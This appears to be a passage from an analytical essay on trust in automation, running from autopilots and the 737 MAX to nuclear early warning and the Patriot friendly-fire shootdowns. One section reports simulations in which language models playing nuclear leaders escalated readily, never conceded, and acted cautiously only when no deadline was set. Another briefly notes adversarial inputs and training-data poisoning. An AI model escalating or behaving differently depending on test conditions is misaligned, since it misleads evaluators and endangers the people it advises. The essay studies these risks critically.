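A team from the US Air Force, NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Swedish air force had flown an early version in 1998. Over 29 flights, the team made more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides, partly to find out whether the system interfered with normal missions. The Air Force did not start fitting the system to its main F-16 fleet until September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots flew into the ground or sea in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

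Nhut Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Most pilots trusted the system, with what the researchers called a healthy scepticism, and stories of rescued colleagues did a good deal to persuade them. When it failed, pilots tended to blame faulty hardware rather than the idea behind it. The researchers had expected pilots to fear for their reputations if the system had to rescue them, but the pilots said this wasn't a problem. However, the display that showed pilots how close they were to an automatic pull-up could change the way they flew.

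In May 2016 a foreign student training in the United States passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The F-16's collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up as the student was regaining consciousness. The two men later visited the NASA centre that had helped develop the system. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* reports that both said one of them would have died without it.

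The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, a count from 2019 or later, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The laboratory developed the technology and has reason to promote it, so the individual rescues are better evidence than the percentage. The system has had faults, since Air Force Reserve Command mentions a test squadron that checks fixes for problems found in service. But pilots knew what the system was meant to do and could see it work, and if it failed to act, they were no worse off than without it.

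### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could also move the nose without the pilot's command, but Boeing did not tell pilots about it. The aircraft, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines set further forward than on earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some extreme manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, and do so again after the pilot had corrected it. The designers of automatic landing had ruled out relying on one channel in this way half a century earlier.

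In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing wanted this partly because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of a million dollars per aircraft if they turned out to need it. Its technical argument was that pilots already knew a procedure for a tail that moved by itself. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and carry out the procedure within seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

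On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. Most 737 pilots first learned of the system from material Boeing sent to airlines over the next two weeks. Officials of the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing that November and were furious that nobody had told them what was on their aircraft. A Boeing executive replied that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information.

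Telling the pilots was not enough to prevent another accident. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX had the same kind of failure just after take-off. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the procedure required, but at that speed they needed the motor because they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

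China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe the day after, and the FAA on 13 March. American airlines could not fly passengers on it again until the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared readings from both sensors and shut down if they disagreed. MCAS could act only once in response to a high reading, and always weakly enough for a pilot to overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also separated some wiring and added MCAS to the manual. Every MAX pilot had to train in a simulator, an expense Boeing had tried to spare its customers.

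The crashes also damaged trust in the FAA, because it had approved the original design and had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. European officials, who had long relied heavily on American certification, did their own review and test flights before allowing the MAX back in January 2021. The head of the FAA, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Some American carriers let nervous passengers change to another flight, but the aircraft soon returned to regular service around the world. Pilots and regulators still accepted automation in general, but they wanted to know what the software did and to be able to override it, and they no longer relied on the manufacturer's assurances about either.

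### One pilot, or none

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot leave the cockpit during the cruise. The proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, would let one pilot fly alone for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. Airbus hoped to have the technology ready by 2025.

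In its latest finding on the idea, from June 2025, EASA concluded that with present cockpits a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) give the reasons in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drawing on earlier research, surveys of pilots, and trials in A320 and A350 simulators. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot has collapsed, and can detect a partial or subtle loss of capacity sooner or better than any sensor they examined. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In one trial a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back. Using the toilet is also a problem, because the person flying can't leave the seat.

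The finding does not establish that such flights would be dangerous. In the simulator trials on sleep, interrupted rest had no measurable effect on crews' performance, though few pilots took part. Manufacturers had also withheld details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge those systems. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to remove a pilot, as it did with automatic landing, and the manufacturers have not met it. EASA now wants new cockpit technology to be proven in normal two-pilot flights first. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027.

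Pilots' unions, which have jobs to protect, have campaigned hard against the proposal. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, published by ALPA, reports that 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot rule. The union's president credited this pressure with stalling the plan. Airbus has argued that sleeping in shifts would relieve fatigue, while ALPA replies that airlines should give pilots more rest. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots questioned by the European Cockpit Association, a union body, had experienced "microsleeps". Either side can use that figure, since a tired pilot might benefit from a planned nap but is also a poor choice to leave alone at the controls.

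American regulators have recently become stricter about smaller jets too. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that the exempted jets had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations with one pilot. Because neither group had a second pilot, the comparison can't show what one would have prevented, and the FAA also found falsified training records. Still, the higher rate suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft designed for two pilots.

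Removing both pilots is much less popular, although survey results vary widely. In a survey by the bank UBS, 54 per cent of passengers said they would refuse to board a pilotless plane (Nusca, 2017). Two years later ANSYS, which sells engineering software, surveyed more than 22,000 people and found that 58 per cent would fly in a self-flying aircraft within the next decade (Creedy, 2019, *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft*). The International Transport Workers' Federation, whose members include pilots' unions, found that 76 per cent would be uncomfortable without a pilot on board (Fortune, 2024). Each sponsor got a result that suited it, and agreeing to fly at some point in the next ten years is easier than agreeing to board today.

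The newest survey, in *Feasibility and challenges of pilotless passenger aircraft* (2025), found that only 23 per cent of 312 passengers were willing to fly without a pilot. The sample is too small to reliably measure world opinion or any change since 2017. Of the 15 pilots interviewed for the same study, 14 said that automation improves safety, and 12 opposed removing human pilots entirely. They valued the machine for routine work but wanted a person there to handle whatever its designers had failed to foresee.

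The aviation industry is still winning acceptance for automation one function at a time. In September 2026 a converted Cessna Caravan belonging to Joby Aviation flew itself across the United States. Paul (2026), in *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight*, reports that it handled taxiing, take-offs, bad weather and landings without a human pilot. CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom* (2026) adds that a pilot was on board in case of emergency but never touched the controls, while operators followed the flight from the ground. Another company, Reliable Robotics, plans to begin with an advanced autopilot that a pilot supervises from the cockpit, and hopes for certification within two years. Moving that pilot to a control room on the ground is reportedly at least three years away. Cargo flights will probably come first.

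## Does the autopilot's record carry over to nuclear weapons?

The autopilot's record carries over to nuclear weapons only in part. It gives some reason to trust software that detects missiles or routes messages, because engineers can test that software often and see when it fails, but very little reason to trust software with the decision to launch. Airlines came to rely on automation because they could use it millions of times, find out quickly when it went wrong, and usually recover. The autopilot also had to handle bad weather but no enemy, and a pilot who would die in a crash supervised it. An automatic launcher would have almost none of these advantages.

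### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing in every trial. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, one can be 95 per cent confident that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

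Showing that a machine fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The world's airlines can build up a record of that size because they make tens of millions of flights a year. As a generous illustration, an automatic launcher might have run every day for 45 years, or about 16,400 days, without a wrongful launch. That record would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 5,500 per day (3/16,400). A launcher that failed that often would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake in any one year. Lowering the limit to one in a million per day would take more than 8,000 years of running without error.

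Most of those days would also pass without a crisis. A launcher is most likely to fail during a crisis, when forces are on alert and its sensors pick up things they have never picked up before. Even if it handled ten crises without a mistake, by the same reasoning its failure rate could still be as high as about one crisis in four.

Engineers have ways round this problem, such as the simulations that the designers of automatic landing checked against real landings. Armed forces can do some of this too, by test-firing missiles, running exercises and feeding invented attacks into copies of the warning system. These tests give evidence about whether the equipment works and whether crews follow their procedures. But nobody can check a simulated nuclear attack against a real one. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that strategists rely on wargames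 because there are no nuclear wars between states to observe.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

A pilot usually learns within seconds that an autopilot has done something wrong. Even with the 737 MAX, where feedback came much too late, regulators grounded the plane after two crashes in under five months, and Boeing rewrote the software.

Missile-warning software gets this kind of feedback for part of its job. Many countries test missiles and launch spacecraft, so satellites regularly detect real rockets, and engineers can check whether the software identified them correctly. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a machine's bad outputs only if they can test them against the truth. Engineers can't run that test on the software's judgement that a nuclear war is starting, because no missile launch has ever started one. The lack of real cases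 matters particularly for machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples.

Mistakes in aviation are also easier to undo. A crew that doesn't like an automatic approach can climb away and try again. Officers can call off a bomber alert, but nobody can recall a launched missile, and the enemy's retaliation might kill the people who would have investigated the fault.

### How much is an alarm worth?

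The chance that an alarm is real depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Nobody knows the true figures, so this example assumes that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that they give a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

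Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the satellites would detect 99 of them. They would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real, or about 9 per cent. Written as a formula:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

The satellites in this example are very good, but attacks are so much rarer than faults that most alarms are still false.

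An added radar with the same error rates as the satellites but entirely separate faults would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and an average of only 0.1 of the 1,000 false alarms. An alarm from both would be real about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the radar shared the satellites' fault, it would confirm all the false alarms as well, and the figure would stay at 9 per cent. If even a tenth of the false alarms had a cause that affected both sensors, an alarm from both would be real only about half the time.

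Lin believes that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. Whether it would have depends on where the system got its data. A program connected directly to the satellite and radar sites might have detected the conflict between their data and the tape even sooner than the officers did. But its designers would have had to foresee that false data could enter the computer after the sensors.

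The same arithmetic is a good reason to automate some of the warning. If software cut false alarms by 90 per cent, a satellite alarm in the example would be real about 50 per cent of the time instead of 9. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several attempts to do this. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for readings that suggest a broken sensor. This last kind of program might have caught the faulty chip of 1980.

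Agahi adds that software which detects launches well may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. That context goes into the starting probability in the calculation. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000, the same satellite alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. No sensor can supply the starting probability. Petrov made this kind of judgement when he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. People can also get it badly wrong, since a leader who mistakenly thinks war is close will find a false alarm convincing.

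### An enemy who studies the machine

The hazards an autopilot handles, such as fog, are rarely deliberate attempts to fool it. Aircraft near war zones do sometimes receive false satellite-navigation signals, but their crews have other instruments and can usually land somewhere else. A nuclear warning system has to work against a government that has spent decades and a great deal of money learning how the system behaves.

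Horowitz and colleagues give two reasons why this is worse for machine learning than for older software. An attacker can design data that makes a neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, misidentify its input while reporting high confidence. When they wrote in 2019, nobody had a complete solution to this problem. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the examples a program learns from, so that it learns the wrong thing. The older rule-based programs used in autopilots work well in predictable conditions but often do badly in new ones, which an enemy has good reason to create.

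An enemy would normally want to hide a real attack rather than fake one, since a convincing fake would invite retaliation. A third country or a terrorist group might want to fake one. Deception also undermines the calculation about two sensors, which assumes that their errors are independent, because an attacker who knows that the satellites and the radar must agree will try to deceive both.

### Who shares the danger?

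Airline passengers know that the pilot will die with them if the aircraft crashes. A president who orders a nuclear attack would probably also die in the retaliation or lose people he loves, whereas software has no life or loved ones to lose. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, where Zhao suggests that AI models may not understand stakes in the way people do.

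However, danger doesn't always make people careful. A leader who expects to lose his missiles within minutes has a reason to fire them first, and unlike a machine, he might panic. Shared danger protects the public best when the person deciding believes that waiting is safer than acting. Waiting is usually safer in a cockpit when the autopilot's reliability is in doubt, but in a nuclear crisis that depends on whether enough of the country's weapons would survive a first strike.

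### AI models in simulated crises

No nuclear state is known to have given an AI model any part in a launch decision, so the evidence on how one would behave comes from simulations. This evidence matters mainly because officials may ask such models for advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could help cause a war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information.

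The best-known simulation is described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three large language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

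The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took an action at the tactical nuclear level or above, the other backed down only 18 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained, seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Someone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. The result is still worrying for nuclear command,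 because the decisions people most want to automate are the ones with a deadline.

The results are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. There were only twenty-one games, and the companies have since released newer models that may behave differently. The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory and enough territory won the game, so the models were to some extent just playing to win.

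A rule about accidents also pushed the results towards war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of these accidents. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, the rule had replaced a less severe choice by GPT-5.2 with all-out war, and the game ended before GPT-5.2 could respond. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne reports all this himself, but Jacobs describes the accidents as cases where the models went further than their own reasoning supported.

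The 95 per cent figure also caused confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it in the headline to signals such as alerts and threats, but quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. His paper gives 95 per cent for both.

Panda and Reddie argue that such games show only how language models behave, so they aren't evidence about human crises. They also offer a plausible reason for the models' aggression. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on seeming willing. Officials express many of their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the text that models are trained on.

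A larger test produced much less nuclear use than Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with different countries in the leading role. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Most of these answers were threats, and no model chose actual use more than about 2 per cent of the time. Each scenario was a single question, with no opponent and no territory to win, which may explain much of the difference.

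The models' inconsistency was more striking. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. They shuffled the options each time and ran the models with some randomness. An operator could reduce that randomness, but more consistent answers wouldn't necessarily be better. Language can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and a model chooses that side's last move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. A regulator probably wouldn't certify an autopilot whose commands varied with language in this way.

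### Is hesitation a safeguard?

Opponents of automatic launch often argue that human hesitation is a protection. People put off terrible decisions, look for reasons not to believe bad news and ask someone else to check. Lin writes that people without a genuine fear of nuclear war, or horror at its consequences, are probably not the best people to decide on it. On this view, it was a good sign that Brezhnev's hand shook during the 1972 exercise.

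The warning example shows how much a delay can help. An officer who acts at once on the satellite alarm does so when the chance of an attack is 9 per cent. If he stalls for ten minutes until the radar data arrive, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent if the radar detects missiles and falls to about 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. He gets this better information even if he stalls only because he is frightened.

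A programmer could build in the same delay, as Perimeter's designers did with its checklist. But it is much harder to program a machine to hesitate for a reason nobody anticipated, such as the erratic numbers that made officers suspicious in 1980.

The usual reply is that people have been lucky. Payne calls this survivorship bias, because historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear war, so the restraint they find may be more fragile than it looks. The known false alarms are too few to rule out luck. People correctly judged the alarm of 1979, the two of June 1980 and the one of 1983, but if they wrongly believed one such alarm in three, they would still get four in a row right about one time in five. The human record is therefore open to the same objection as the imaginary launcher's 45 quiet years. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, since the people on duty were in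 different countries and had different reasons for doubt, and one person's mistake would not have been enough to launch anything.

If hesitation is valuable, a machine might be able to add some. The LessWrong critique suggests that future treaties could use AI systems that can object to a launch or veto it but can never begin one. Armed forces already accept electronic locks on warheads, which similarly can prevent a weapon's use but not initiate it. They would probably be less willing to accept a veto, because a machine that mistook a real attack for a false alarm could stop the country from retaliating.

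## What happens to people who supervise a reliable machine?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less over time, and they lose practice at the work it does. When it fails, they are often less able to take over than they would have been before it was installed. This is a problem for any arrangement in which software does most of the work and a human watches, because human hesitation can prevent a mistaken nuclear launch only if the person is still examining the evidence.

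### Why supervisors get worse

*Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic explanation. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Engineers at these plants often automated a job because they thought the operators were unreliable. But they could automate only the parts they understood, so the operators were left with the rest, mostly watching the machine and dealing with its failures.

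Handling those failures takes skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who wants to move a process to a new level makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting himself. Bainbridge pointed out that a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. The first automated plants could rely on supervisors who had once done the work manually, but later supervisors would never have done it.

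A supervisor also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once can't do that. An American president who joins a warning conference with perhaps ten minutes to decide is worse off than the plant operator, because he has probably spent the day on something else.

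Attention is just as hard to keep up. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed targets late in their watches. Bainbridge cited his work as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators write readings in a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

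Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The supervisor can't follow the computer's calculations as it makes them, so he can only assess whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement the engineers thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It can be possible in missile warning, where a supervisor may know things the computer doesn't, as Petrov did in 1983, but a supervisor who knows only what the software shows him has no independent way to check it.

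The less often a machine fails, the less practice its supervisor gets, so the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Simulators help, but instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Bainbridge also remarked in passing that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. If she was right, people keep a human supervisor partly for reassurance, whether or not the supervisor can do the job.

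### What the experiments found

Bainbridge's paper was an argument with few measurements of its own. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had to steer manually to stay on a target, manage the fuel, and monitor software that checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, all at once. If the software missed a malfunction, they had to catch it themselves.

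For some participants, the software detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant software were much worse at noticing malfunctions it missed. The usually quoted detection rates are about 33 per cent for them and 82 per cent for the people whose software kept changing. Since some of the constant software caught only about 56 per cent of malfunctions, its consistency seems to have mattered more than its accuracy.

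When watching the systems was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. They missed failures in the main experiment because they also had to attend constantly to steering and fuel, and because the software seemed to be working.

The study was small, and the software failed several times in every session, whereas an officer who watches for a nuclear attack may serve a whole career without a serious false alarm. He may also have nothing else to do on a quiet night, which would help him according to this experiment but not according to Mackworth's.

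Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's wrong advice, also persists despite training and instructions. A commander is therefore unlikely to achieve much by ordering his crews to stay alert.

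Some psychologists dislike the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that it blames operators for missing signals when the fault may lie in the design of the system. A supervisor who rarely checks may simply be using his time well. Suppose that each time he looks at a gauge there is a probability p of finding a fault, that catching it would save a loss L, and that looking costs him c. Looking is worth it only if

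p × L > c

Suppose a person supervising a machine finds a fault once in every 1,000 checks, and catching each fault saves 500 minutes of repair work. Each check then saves half a minute on average. If a check takes a whole minute, he should check less often. He will miss some faults, and an investigator who sees only those will call him complacent.

The critics are right that a missed signal doesn't prove carelessness. In nuclear warning, though, the loss from missing a real signal is so large that almost any check is worth the effort. Checking is tedious work that the officer must do on every shift, and it will probably never make a difference while he is on duty. He learns from experience that it isn't worthwhile, and in almost any other job he would be right.

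*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) goes further and argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. The paper is a commentary on existing theories and findings, not a new test of complacency. If its argument is right, no selection or training could produce a warning officer who never lapses, and a safe system would have to allow for lapses.

### Two airliners

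On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines TriStar was approaching Miami when the light that confirmed the nose wheel was down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and flew out over the Everglades to deal with the problem. The captain and first officer struggled with the light fitting, and the flight engineer climbed into a compartment below the cockpit to check whether the wheel was down.

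According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, somebody probably bumped the control column. This released the autopilot's hold on altitude, and the aircraft began to descend so gently that nobody felt it. When it had dropped 250 feet, a chime sounded at the engineer's station, but the engineer was not there. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar and asked the crew how things were coming along. He knew that the display sometimes briefly showed wrong altitudes, and he did not mention the figure. The aircraft hit the swamp, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. The nose wheel had been down, but its indicator bulbs had burnt out.

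The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. The crew behaved much as Parasuraman's participants later did, leaving the automated job unwatched because a manual one seemed more urgent. The controller had learned to discount an unreliable display, so he also failed to act when it was right.

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 were looking ahead at the runway, unlike Eastern's crew, who knew how to fly their aircraft but were looking elsewhere. On 6 July 2013 the Asiana crew's Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, so the pilot, who was still learning to fly the 777, had to judge it largely by eye. The aircraft was too high, and he selected an autopilot mode that unexpectedly made it start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the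 thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a state in which it no longer controlled the speed, though he believed it still did.

The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103. None of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted until it was some 200 feet up. When they tried to climb away, they were below 100 feet, too low and slow to succeed. The tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB attributed the pilots' poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for explaining the throttle badly, and recommended that the airline let its pilots fly manually more often. The NTSB therefore shared both Bainbridge's concern about skills and the critics' concern about design.

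Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation has made flying safer overall, although over-reliance remains a risk. Neither accident contradicts this. An airline can accept an occasional accident of this kind if automation prevents many more of other kinds, but nobody could accept an occasional accident with a nuclear launcher, even if automation prevented many others.

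### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The supervisor's problem also arises with weapons such as Patriot, an American air-defence system. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes it as a mobile system that detects, tracks and shoots down aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Its computers identify each object on the radar using information such as its position, speed and electronic emissions. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

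Patriot has two ways of firing. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, he is on the loop, and the system fires unless he stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to defend against Soviet missiles, using interceptors with nuclear warheads. Once somebody gave permission to begin, Safeguard's computer mostly fought the battle.

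Hawley thought this reasonable for Safeguard, which would have operated at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar returns. Early studies found its software too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

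The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's mind about automatic operation. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war and, according to Hawley, then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the known hazards of supervising automation, but his conversations with the people who developed the system and its training had no effect. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues cite, made automatic engagement the default.

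Patriot control officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computers had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's IFF (identification friend or foe) query had got no valid answer. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft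 as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then tried to add a second check on every target by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's radar picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the plane and killed the pilot.

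An operator apparently approved the engagement in one case and failed to prevent it in the other. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed a wrongly identified target. This fits the British inquiry's findings on the Tornado. Requiring approval did not help because the crew had no better information than the computer and had learned to trust it.

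The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed several failures. It found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data from other radars and aircraft often failed to reach the batteries, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Board also criticised the Army for operating Patriot largely automatically and training operators to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

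Patriot was reliable enough for crews to trust it heavily, but it was still dangerous. It correctly engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and it shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles that two of its 11 engagements were mistakes, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A crew member who judged the system by his daily experience would have found it almost perfect. Yet he had reason to be suspicious when it signalled him to fire, because real targets were so rare. Most alarms from a very good missile-warning satellite could be false for the same reason.

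The general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at supervising automation of this kind, and that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought that unfair, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

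After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew could get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, used incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

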